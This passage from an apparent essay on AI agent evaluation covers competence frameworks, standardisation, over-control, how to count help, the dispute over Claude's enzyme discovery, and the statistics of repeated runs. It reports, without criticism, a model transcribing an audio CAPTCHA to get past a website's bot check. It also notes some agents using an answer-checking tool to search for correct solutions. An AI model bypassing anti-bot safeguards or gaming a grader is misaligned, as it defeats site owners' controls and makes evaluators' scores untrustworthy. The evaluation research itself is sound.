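An evaluator can't determine from the statistics which conditions ought to count. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has a useful way of dividing the problem, described in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his textbook *Epistemology*. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and divides it into seat, shape and situation. A driver's seat is her underlying skill, which lies in her brain, nervous system and body and remains even when she is asleep or drunk. Her shape is her present state, such as whether she is awake, sober and alert. Her situation includes the road surface and the lighting. The seat alone is her innermost competence, seat and shape together are her inner competence, and all three make up her complete competence.

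Distinguishing innermost competence from complete competence avoids the choice that Barack and Jaegle's argument seemed to require, between crediting the agent alone and crediting the agent and its context together. A good driver on an icy road still has her innermost competence but lacks the complete competence to drive well there.

Suppose we compare two drivers by the share of trips on which they make no errors. When the first driver is alert, her share is 98% on clear roads and 85% in fog. When she is tired, as she is on 20% of her trips, it is 90% on clear roads and 60% in fog. The second driver never drives tired and makes no errors on 97% of trips on clear roads and 88% in fog. Both meet fog on 10% of their trips, and for the first driver that rate is the same whether she is alert or tired.

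| What the test measures | Shape | Situation | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost competence | alert | clear road | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Inner competence | as it comes | clear road | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Complete competence | as it comes | as it comes | 94.8% | 96.1% |

An examiner who wants to know whether someone has learned to drive should fix both shape and situation at good values, since a failure by an exhausted candidate is weak evidence about the skill. An insurer should average over both as they occur. A bus company that cancels its services in fog needs the middle row, which fixes situation but lets shape vary.

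If the agent is just the language model, its seat is the trained weights. Its shape includes the reasoning-effort setting and how much of its working memory is already full, and its situation includes the harness, tools and files it works with. A researcher who wants to know what the weights make possible should therefore set the effort high and find a harness that suits the model. A company should test at the effort level it intends to pay for.

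Somebody still has to decide which shapes and situations are acceptable. Sosa says a community selects them beforehand, according to what it values. For example, nobody tests drivers when they are drunk or underwater. The selection can be contentious. Sosa denies that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's drug-induced shape gave him a genuine competence, while the reviewer suggests that this might depend on how someone uses the enhancement. An evaluator can't avoid such choices, but can publish them before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose conditions afterwards to favour a preferred agent.

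### When agents face different mixtures

The two drivers met fog equally often. When agents face different mixes of conditions or tasks, their raw success rates can be badly misleading. If agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks, but A gets mostly easy ones and B mostly hard ones, A could succeed more often even if B is more competent.

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Equal weight on easy and hard |
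|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 55% |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% | 67.5% |

A is 25 points ahead overall, although B did better on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy, standardisation, is to calculate each agent's success rate separately for each kind of task and then combine the rates with the same weights for both agents:

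standardised score(a) = w · easy rate(a) + (1 − w) · hard rate(a)

When w is 0.5, B leads by 67.5% to 55%. When w is 0.8, as in A's own mixture, B leads by 84% to 76%. B's lead is 5w + 20(1 − w) points, which is positive for every possible w. The weights therefore affect only the size of the lead, whereas in the earlier example of repairs and research they determined which agent led.

Standardisation works for circumstances as well as tasks, but it needs results from every agent in every category. If A had attempted no hard tasks, no choice of weights could have made up for the missing results. The rates here are also fairly uncertain because two of the cells have only 20 attempts.

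Whether to standardise also depends on how the agents got their mixtures of tasks. If a manager assigned the tasks, the difference between the mixtures is not evidence about the agents, and standardisation rightly removes it. But if A picked its tasks from a shared queue, its mixture is partly a result of its own choices.

### Over-control

Over-control means fixing a condition that the agent would otherwise have brought about itself. Suppose that a working search tool raises any agent's chance of completing a task from 30% to 90%. One agent writes a working tool on 80% of its attempts, and another on 20%. Without intervention, the first agent succeeds 78% of the time and the second 42%. If the evaluator gives both a finished tool, both score 90%, and if the evaluator forbids tools, both score 30%. Either way, the 36-point gap disappears, even though the agents still differ in their ability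 to write the tool.

The 90% figure is right for a customer who will supply the tool anyway. To measure what the agents can do on their own, it is better to fix what is in place before the agent acts and leave alone what follows from its actions. The evaluator gives every agent the same starting tools, budget and people to ask, and does not interfere with the tools the agents build or the questions they ask.

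Some tests don't measure how well an agent chooses when to act. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa contrasts an archer in a competition with Diana, the huntress. The competitor has almost no say over the distance, the light or when to shoot, so the competition measures aim but not this judgement. Diana can wait for a closer target, and if she shoots at hopeless odds, the shot is poor in one respect even if she hits through skill. Letting an agent choose freely has its own problem, because an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss. Sosa considers that competence unimpressive because it is reliable but narrow. If an agent chose its own easy tasks, the evaluator should report how many hard ones it passed over.

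Two cases from Li and colleagues show how a harness can hide a model's skill. In PI, a command that never finishes runs until the deadline unless the model sets a time limit, while the other harnesses set one automatically. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI, a habit that matters much less in the other harnesses. Kimi K3 set none in an image-editing task in PI, and its command hung until the 40 minutes ran out. When the same fault occurred in openJiuwen, the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and Kimi then diagnosed the problem and finished the task. Testing only in PI would therefore miss Kimi's ability to recover from the error, and testing only in a harness with automatic limits would miss GPT's ability to prevent it.

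In the other case, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check that websites use to keep programs out, and in three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third sent an automatic instruction to continue, so the model transcribed the audio version with speech-recognition software, got through and earned full marks. Because no person was available to respond, the first two harnesses counted the request for help as a failure, though many employers would want an agent to make it.

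### Whether identical conditions are fair

Identical conditions can be unfair to agents that are less well equipped for them. Comparative psychologists have argued about this for decades. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) trace the argument to Bitterman, who suggested in 1965 that fish might do badly on a learning test because of what he called a contextual variable, such as their hunger or the demands on their senses.

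Colombo and Scarf's best example is a test in which an animal sees a sample shape and must then choose the matching one from a pair. Researchers use new shapes to check whether it has grasped the idea of matching or only memorised the arrangements. Monkeys pass after training with two shapes and a single response to the sample. Pigeons failed until researchers made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained them with three shapes instead of two. The third shape raised the number of arrangements from 4 to 12. After these changes, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from the monkeys'. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how much adjustment of this kind they need. On this view, the two species have the same maximum score, but monkeys would have a higher average across training procedures.

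An animal can fail a test because the equipment doesn't suit its body. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) hung fruit out of reach of three elephants and gave them sticks, but none of them used the sticks to get it. Foerder and colleagues think that holding a stick curls back the tip of the trunk, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel its way to the food. In his seventh session, a young male, Kandula, rolled a plastic cube under the fruit and stood on it. Two females never moved the tub they had for the same purpose, so suitable equipment did not guarantee success. Providing the cube adapted the test to Kandula's body, but putting it directly under the fruit would have been over-control, because he could then have reached the food without showing whether he could think of moving the cube.

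A shared test can also favour an unexpected species. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) offered animals two options with the same immediate reward, only one of which led to a second reward later. The researchers had modelled the task on how cleaner wrasse treat the larger fish they clean, and the wrasse beat all three primates.

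*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* requires that every animal can perceive the apparatus, can handle it easily and is motivated to take part. Software agents can also have trouble handling their tools. Kimi K3 often called OpenHands' editing tool without including the text it wanted to write, and OpenHands ended 48 runs after Kimi repeated this mistake. In one of those runs, Kimi had worked out its design but had not written any code, and the same design passed in two other harnesses. A zero for that run is accurate for anyone who plans to use Kimi in OpenHands, but it is poor evidence about Kimi's ability to design software.

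*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* considers it equally problematic to give every species the same test and to adapt the test to each species, partly because adaptation makes it harder to tell why a species failed. This is a good reason to be cautious about failures, but success on an adapted test is stronger evidence, provided that the adaptation did not do part of the task for the subject. AI systems can repeat a test without remembering it, so evaluators seldom have to choose and can run both versions, as ARC Prize now does with its standard and adapted harnesses. Developers should have equal time and money for adapting the test, or the scores will partly measure their budgets.

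### What to report with a score

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose that evaluators publish a card with their results stating, among other things, which factors they averaged over and which they held fixed. Evaluators should give the value of each fixed factor, the weights used in each average, and the full list of options tried for each maximum. Readers also need to know what counts as part of the agent, what condition it was in, how much time and money it could spend, which tools and people it could turn to for help, and whether anyone adapted the test for it. If evaluators report the results and number of attempts for each category of task, readers can apply their own weights.

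A report of Kimi K3's best result on ALE-CLI can cover much of this in a few lines: "Kimi K3 scored 54.9% on 99 tasks in openJiuwen 0.1.18, the best of four harnesses; the others gave 48.0%, 41.7% and 39.2%. The model ran at high reasoning effort, with one counted run per task and a two-hour limit for most tasks." If the report also lists the harness for each score, a company that uses OpenHands can see that it should plan on 39.2%.

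## How to count help

A hint can raise an agent's success rate without making the agent more competent. So can better tools, extra time, practice on the same tasks or a person who steps in.

These kinds of help work in different ways, and an evaluator has to record different things about each:

| Kind of help | Example in software repair | Why success rises | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The name of the faulty file | The agent doesn't have to find the fault | The exact text supplied |
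| Tools | A program that tests each repair | The agent catches mistakes it would have missed | The tools available and how often the agent used them |
| Time and computing power | Fifty attempts instead of one | A rare success becomes likely to happen at least once | Time, money and number of attempts |
| Prior training | Practice on the same faults | The agent can recall a repair instead of working one out | Whether the training data included the tasks |
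| Human intervention | An engineer who vetoes bad plans | The engineer's judgement replaces the agent's | Each intervention and who made it |

Extra attempts are the easiest kind of help to price. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solves one challenge on 1.7% of attempts, and each attempt costs $3.81, so a success costs about $224 on average. If the attempts are independent, 135 of them would cost about $514 and give a 90% chance of at least one success, although the model's chance on each attempt would still be 1.7%.

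This only works if the buyer can recognise a success. That is easy when the aim is to break into a computer, but when the model proposes research ideas, someone has to pick out the good one, which is a further kind of help. A failure is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how much help the model had. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent on an unsolved task, including on tools and human assistance, because giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000.

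### An experiment with 432 combinations

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied several kinds of help at once. They gave an agent four scientific tasks and a set of specialist models, trained by other researchers for particular scientific problems. In three of the tasks, the agent had to find the right specialist and operate it correctly: estimating the redshift of galaxies (how much their light has stretched on its way to us) from images, predicting how RNA strands fold, and recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The fourth was a multiple-choice astronomy test on which the language model did better without the specialist.

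For each task, they varied five things:

- **Information:** only the task description; the name of the relevant specialist as well; instructions for running it as well; or a full recipe for the task on top of these.
- **Time:** 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- **Language model:** Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters.
- **Reasoning:** none, reasoning that the harness discarded after each step, or reasoning that it kept.
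- **Verification:** four levels, from no mention of checking the answer to an instruction not to submit without convincing evidence.

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations per task. With five runs of each, the main experiment had 8,640 runs, and further tests with other models and an extra tool brought the total to 18,240.

To put different tasks on one scale, Wiedmann and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the language model and the specialist the agent had closed:

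gap closed = (S − B) ÷ (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score (not the success mapping), B is the score of the language model answering by itself, and R is the specialist's score when the researchers ran it properly. On the promoter task, B was −0.030, R was 0.746 and the agents averaged 0.625. The agents therefore closed 84% of the gap between B and R (0.655 ÷ 0.776).

The measure can make an agent look better than it is when B is very low. The researchers scored redshift estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. The language model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. The agents averaged −0.109, which is worse than guessing the average, yet they closed 75% of the gap. Guessing the average would have closed 78%. If the gap were measured from that guess instead of from the language model's score, the agents would have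 closed −14% of it.

Gap closed also leaves out runs that ended without an answer. On RNA folding, agents closed 85% of the gap in the runs they finished, but they finished only 62% of all runs. If the unfinished runs are counted as closing none of the gap, the figure drops to 53%. An evaluator who reports gap closed should therefore also give S, B, R and the share of runs that finished.

### Why information mattered most

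Wiedmann and colleagues measured each factor's effect as the difference in average gap closed between its best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread among repeated runs of the same combination. That spread accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among serious attempts.

| Factor | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Language model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
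| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on all three tasks, and agents with more of it also finished sooner and at lower cost. A company that runs agents like these should probably write better instructions before it pays for a larger model. Evaluators should be careful too, because a few extra lines in the task description can matter more than the difference between the models they are testing.

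But the ranking depends on which levels the researchers chose. The recipe for the redshift task included working code for the main steps, and agents that had it matched the specialist's 0.753 at every time limit. When agents had only the instructions for running the specialist, 66% to 76% of finished runs failed to clearly beat the average guess. So on this task the large effect of information came mostly from the recipe, which left the agent little to work out. If the researchers had compared a much weaker language model with a much stronger one, the choice of model might have ranked first.

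The ranking also changed when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. With that model, time had a larger effect than information on all three tasks.

The effect of extra time also depended on how much information the agents had. On the redshift task, agents with only the task description scored −0.43 on average with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20, perhaps because they spent the extra time pursuing a bad approach. Agents that knew how to run the specialist improved from −0.61 to −0.38 with the same extra time. Extra time made no difference for agents with the full recipe.

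Some of the help an evaluator offers is harmful. On the astronomy test, the language model alone answered 97% of the questions correctly and the specialist 67%. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs anyway, and averaged 69%. Those that received the recipe for running it did worst, at 62%. An agent that tried the specialist, noticed its mistakes and then ignored its answers would have been more competent than any of these agents, but a test that offers only good advice can't measure that ability.

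### Whether training counts as help

Training differs from other kinds of help because the agent has already absorbed it when the test begins. A customer has no reason to deduct it from the agent's score, just as a patient wouldn't discount a surgeon's skill because it was learned in medical school. The exception is training on the test itself, because an agent that has memorised the answers will do well on those questions but no better than before on similar ones.

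Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues more broadly that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like through priors (knowledge they build into the system) or experience (training data). His extreme example of relying on experience is a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could play any game well, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unlike the stored cases. OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2, beat top human players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

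Chollet proposes to score how efficiently a system acquires skill. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the score is an average of these contributions, weighted by how much the evaluator values each task. He defines the last three terms using the shortest program that would perform the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system receives during training, as a share of the program's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system still lacks even when it has both its priors and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

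Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, so its skill is multiplied by 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. The second has priors of 0.1 and the same experience, so its multiplier is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.25. An ordinary test would score the two equally, but on Chollet's measure the second system scores twice as high. Learning slowly also lowers a system's score, because it adds to the system's experience. If one system has learned everything useful after 10 lessons and another needs 100, the last 90 lessons count as experience only for the second.

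Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a task. Outsiders also seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests, and ARC-AGI-3 follows part of it. The benchmark penalises extra actions, which accounts for experience gained during play but not for experience gained before. A developer who trained a model on thousands of similar games could therefore raise its score without making it a more efficient learner.

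Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do that task. His measure is for people who want to know how a system would handle tasks its developer did not foresee.

### Two ways of measuring an expert's help

Some tasks are so hard for an agent that evaluators learn little from watching it try. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods to estimate such small chances for dangerous tasks. Both methods help the agent and then correct for the help.

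With milestones, the evaluator divides the task into steps that have to happen in order, and tests each step with the earlier ones already complete. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, so its chance of completing the whole task is 1%. With 100 attempts at the whole task, the standard error of the estimate is 1 percentage point, as large as the chance being estimated. With 100 attempts at each step, multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.43 points. Both methods take a similar amount of work, since each attempt at a step covers only part of the task.

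However, the product counts only successes that go through the chosen steps. If the agent completes the task on 1% of attempts by the expected route and on another 4% by routes the evaluator didn't think of, the method gives 1% instead of 5%. This error could be large for tasks like building a website, which can be done in many ways. When the task is dangerous, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating it. Milestones suit tasks with only one plausible sequence of steps.

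How well the agent does on each step also depends on the work it starts from. If an expert wrote the solution to the first step, the agent continues from tidier work than its own and may do better than it would have alone. If it continues from its own successful attempts, there may be only a few, and the estimate then depends heavily on their quality.

The other method is expert best-of-N. Before each action, the agent proposes N possible next steps, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert chooses the first one on the list that would make progress. The lower that step is on the list, the more help the agent has received. Help is measured in bits, and one way to do this counts log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for the proposal in position i, which is 1 bit for the first proposal, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. If the help over the whole task adds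 up to b bits, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is 2⁻ᵇ.

The method counts at least one bit of help for every step, even when the agent's first proposal is always right. Twenty steps that the agent would never get wrong therefore add up to 20 bits, which gives an estimated success chance of about one in a million for a task it would almost always complete. A task with a single hard step, where the expert has to go down to the 1,000th proposal, also takes about 20 bits, but the agent might find that step unaided once in a thousand attempts. Because two tasks with the same bit count can have such different success rates, no formula could convert bits into a reliable estimate.

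An evaluator can avoid this by having the expert count how many of the N proposals at each step would make progress, then multiplying the resulting shares together. Easy steps then contribute a factor of 1. The product may still be too low, because it treats every bad step as fatal, when an agent working alone might notice its mistake and recover. It may also be too high, because the expert's choices may lead the agent into a better position than it would have reached alone. Reporting the help as it happened is safer than turning it into a probability. For example, a report could say "completed with an expert choosing among 10 proposals at each of 14 steps".

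### Agents that ask for help

The agent has no say in the help it gets from milestones and expert choices, but in ordinary work it often has to decide whether to ask for help. That decision depends on how well the agent knows its own limits, so it counts as part of the agent's competence, while the answer the agent gets counts as help.

Suppose four agents can each complete 60% of their tasks alone and always succeed when a question is answered. They differ only in when they ask. The last two columns give successes per 100 tasks after subtracting a penalty for each question. A penalty of 1 equals the value of one completed task.

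| When the agent asks | Questions per 100 tasks | Successes | Net score at a price of 0.1 | Net score at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| On 40 tasks at random | 40 | 76 | 72 | 56 |
| Only when it would fail alone | 40 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Always | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |

The second and third agents ask equally often, so the 24-point gap between them comes entirely from how well they choose when to ask. An evaluator would over-control by forbidding questions, which would score all four agents at 60, or by supplying every answer in advance, which would score them all at 100. The agent that always asks comes second when the penalty per question is small and last when it is large, so the evaluator should set the penalty according to how much an interruption burdens the person who has to answer. The test also needs a person, or a realistic substitute, to answer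 the questions.

Wiedmann and colleagues tested something close to this by giving two agents a tool that compared their current answer with the correct solution whenever they called it. The average gap closed rose from 82% to 92% for the middle-sized Qwen model and from 87% to 89% for Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another developer. The cost per run rose by 46% and 40%, respectively. Telling agents to check their work, without giving them the tool, had done much less. Even the strongest instruction raised the share of runs that compared the answer with some reference only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format.

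Agents did not always use the tool well. On the astronomy test, an agent could have checked both the specialist's answers and its own, and seen that its own were far better. Most runs did call the tool, but accuracy reached only about 72%, compared with 97% for the language model alone. On RNA folding, Step-3.7-Flash never called the tool in 49% of its runs. Other runs called it too often, in one case 111 times while adjusting an answer. The researchers judged that 4.4% of runs were probably using it to search for the correct answer. Deducting points for each question would heavily penalize that strategy while still letting the agent check its work once or twice.

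### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In a planned experiment, an evaluator can run the agent with and without each kind of help. After a single achievement, there are usually no such comparisons, so people argue about who deserves the credit. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a team of Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system pairs a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a row of repeated DNA sequences that look like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

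The agents had nearly every kind of help. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and supplied five examples, but did not publish their exact prompts. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story published by Scripps News, reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report, which scientists reviewed and followed up in the laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

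Prior training became the most disputed form of help. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and identified the repeats more than a year earlier. They had not published this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought his material might have reached the model through training, but found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

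The public evidence does not establish that Mestre's work reached the model. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the discovery of the repeats beside it. Anthropic has some direct evidence for that claim, because Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the transcripts of the search show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA. If so, an agent made the key observation, but that doesn't show how much the scientists' instructions had narrowed the search beforehand.

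Even with complete transcripts, there would be more than one way to divide the credit. Suppose the chance of finding the system was 10% for the agents with a vague instruction, 5% for the scientists without the agents, 80% for both together and zero for neither. If we start with the scientists and add the agents, the agents contribute 75 percentage points. If we start with the agents, they contribute only 10 points and the scientists contribute 70. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that averages over the possible orders, which would give the agents 42.5 points and the scientists 37.5. This convention is reasonable, but it requires all four probabilities, and we have only one observation, a success by the agents and scientists together.

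Anthropic's next biology result led to a similar argument. In November 2026, the company reported that Claude had helped show that bacterial and viral proteins can form vaults, hollow structures that biologists knew from animal and plant cells. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advised the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's vast resources. Mestre objected again because he had been using Claude to write software for modelling how such proteins assemble. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that he found the overlap suspicious and that Anthropic denied any influence.

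Anthropic could still measure some of the help in the enzyme search. It could publish the prompts, rerun the search without the five examples, and have a non-biologist write the instructions. If agents still reported the repeats in most of those searches, the scientists' guidance would look much less important. Testing whether Mestre's drafts helped would be harder, because it would require an equally capable model that had certainly never trained on them.

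## How to separate skill from chance

Even when two agents get the same help, one may do better by luck. The luck can come from the agent's random choices, random events in its environment, or which tasks were chosen for the test. Running the same test again reduces only some of this luck.

### Three sources of luck

A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to very different actions later. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, three runs of one agent on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1. The researchers reset the software to the same state before each run, so the difference came from the agent.

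Averaging over many tasks evens out much of this, but not all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each agent on all 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a 2-point improvement reported from one run may be due to chance.

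Evaluators can't remove all the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero. At that setting, the model should always choose the most probable token, but scores still varied because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. Changing the temperature can also change how good the agent is. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

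The test environment also adds luck to a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a set-up that shut down any task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of such faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then tested the same model and harness at six resource levels. Removing the limits cut these failures from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

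Only part of that increase came from removing bad luck. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, crashes became rarer but the success rate hardly changed, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra memory helped agents do the tasks by letting them install large programs and run heavy tests, so the success rate rose faster than the crash rate fell.

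The choice of tasks affects an agent's score even if the agent answers each task the same way every time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Rerunning the test would produce the same gap every time. But a different 100 questions of the same kind would typically move either score by about 5, so B's lead is very weak evidence that it is better at such questions.

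### More runs or more tasks

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives how these kinds of luck combine. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and runs the agent N times on each. Let ρᵢ be the agent's true chance of success on task i, which is the value of the success mapping for that task.

Start with a single task. One attempt has a variance of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), and averaging N independent attempts divides this by N. This is the within-task variance:

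within-task variance = ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ) ÷ N

Averaging over M tasks divides the mean within-task variance by M. That covers chance in the attempts, but the tasks themselves might be unusually easy or hard for the agent. If the true chances ρᵢ have variance τ² across the population, their average over M random tasks has variance τ²/M. The two contributions add up:

variance of the average pass rate = (τ² + mean within-task variance) ÷ M

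The number of runs, N, affects only the within-task part. The number of tasks, M, divides everything.

With 100 tasks, τ² = 0.09 and an average ρ(1 − ρ) of 0.16, one run per task gives a variance of (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 100 = 0.0025. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of this, or 5 percentage points. Ten runs per task give a variance of (0.09 + 0.016) ÷ 100 and a standard error of about 3.3 points, and further runs on the same tasks cannot bring it below 3 points.

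| Runs per task | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.4 points |

The last column is for an evaluator who cares only about these particular tasks, such as a company that wants an agent to produce the same 100 reports every month. Task sampling then adds no uncertainty, so τ² drops out, and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent would do on other tasks, so the middle column is usually the right one.

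One run of 1,000 tasks costs about as much as ten runs of 100 tasks, but its standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 3.3. An evaluator who can get new tasks cheaply should therefore spend the budget on them. The evaluator still needs repeated runs to measure how consistent an agent is on each task.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

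The formula also assumes that the runs of a task are independent. If a slow server affects every run on a Tuesday, ten runs that day share the same bad luck. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several times and days.

Run-to-run variation can be larger than the effects researchers want to study. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, it accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among serious attempts, and about 61% among all runs that finished. On RNA folding, 72% of configurations submitted an answer in some of their five runs and ran out of time in others.

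If 54% of the variance is noise, a single run per configuration has a reliability of about 0.46 out of 1. Averaging five runs raises it to about 0.81. The 54% is specific to this experiment. If the researchers had included much worse configurations, scores would have varied more between configurations, and noise would have made up a smaller share of the variance.

### Retries and reliability

An average pass rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Two other measures do. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success chance ρ,

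pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

pass^k = ρᵏ

The evaluator works these out for each task and then averages over tasks. Compare an erratic agent, which succeeds half the time on every task, with a steady agent, which always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest:

| Agent | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With one run per task, nobody could tell these agents apart, because both would pass about 50 tasks in 100, with the same standard error of 5 points. Only repeated runs reveal the difference, since all of the erratic agent's variance is within tasks and all of the steady agent's is between tasks.

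Which agent is better depends on whether someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can let the erratic agent try four times and keep the version that passes. A company that wants an agent to run payroll unattended would do better with the steady one, provided it knows which half of the tasks to assign.

Real agents fall somewhere between pure chance and perfect consistency. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues put the share of tasks it passes at least once in five attempts (pass@5) at 52.9%, and the share it passes all five times (pass^5) at 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance at every task, these figures would be 88% and 0.5%. If it always got the same result on a given task, both would be 34.4%.

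The measures can also show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a small Qwen model before and after further training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five settings, but at 20 attempts per task, pass@k was almost the same for both versions. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and it could solve few tasks that it couldn't before.

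Estimating pass^k takes some care. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance at a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator runs it twice. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0%, 25% or 100%, and the average over many such tests is 37.5%, which is too high. The solution is to count combinations of runs instead. If the agent succeeds in s of N runs, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − s, k) ÷ C(N, k)

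pass^k ≈ C(s, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. With two runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 100% if both succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

### Correcting for guesses

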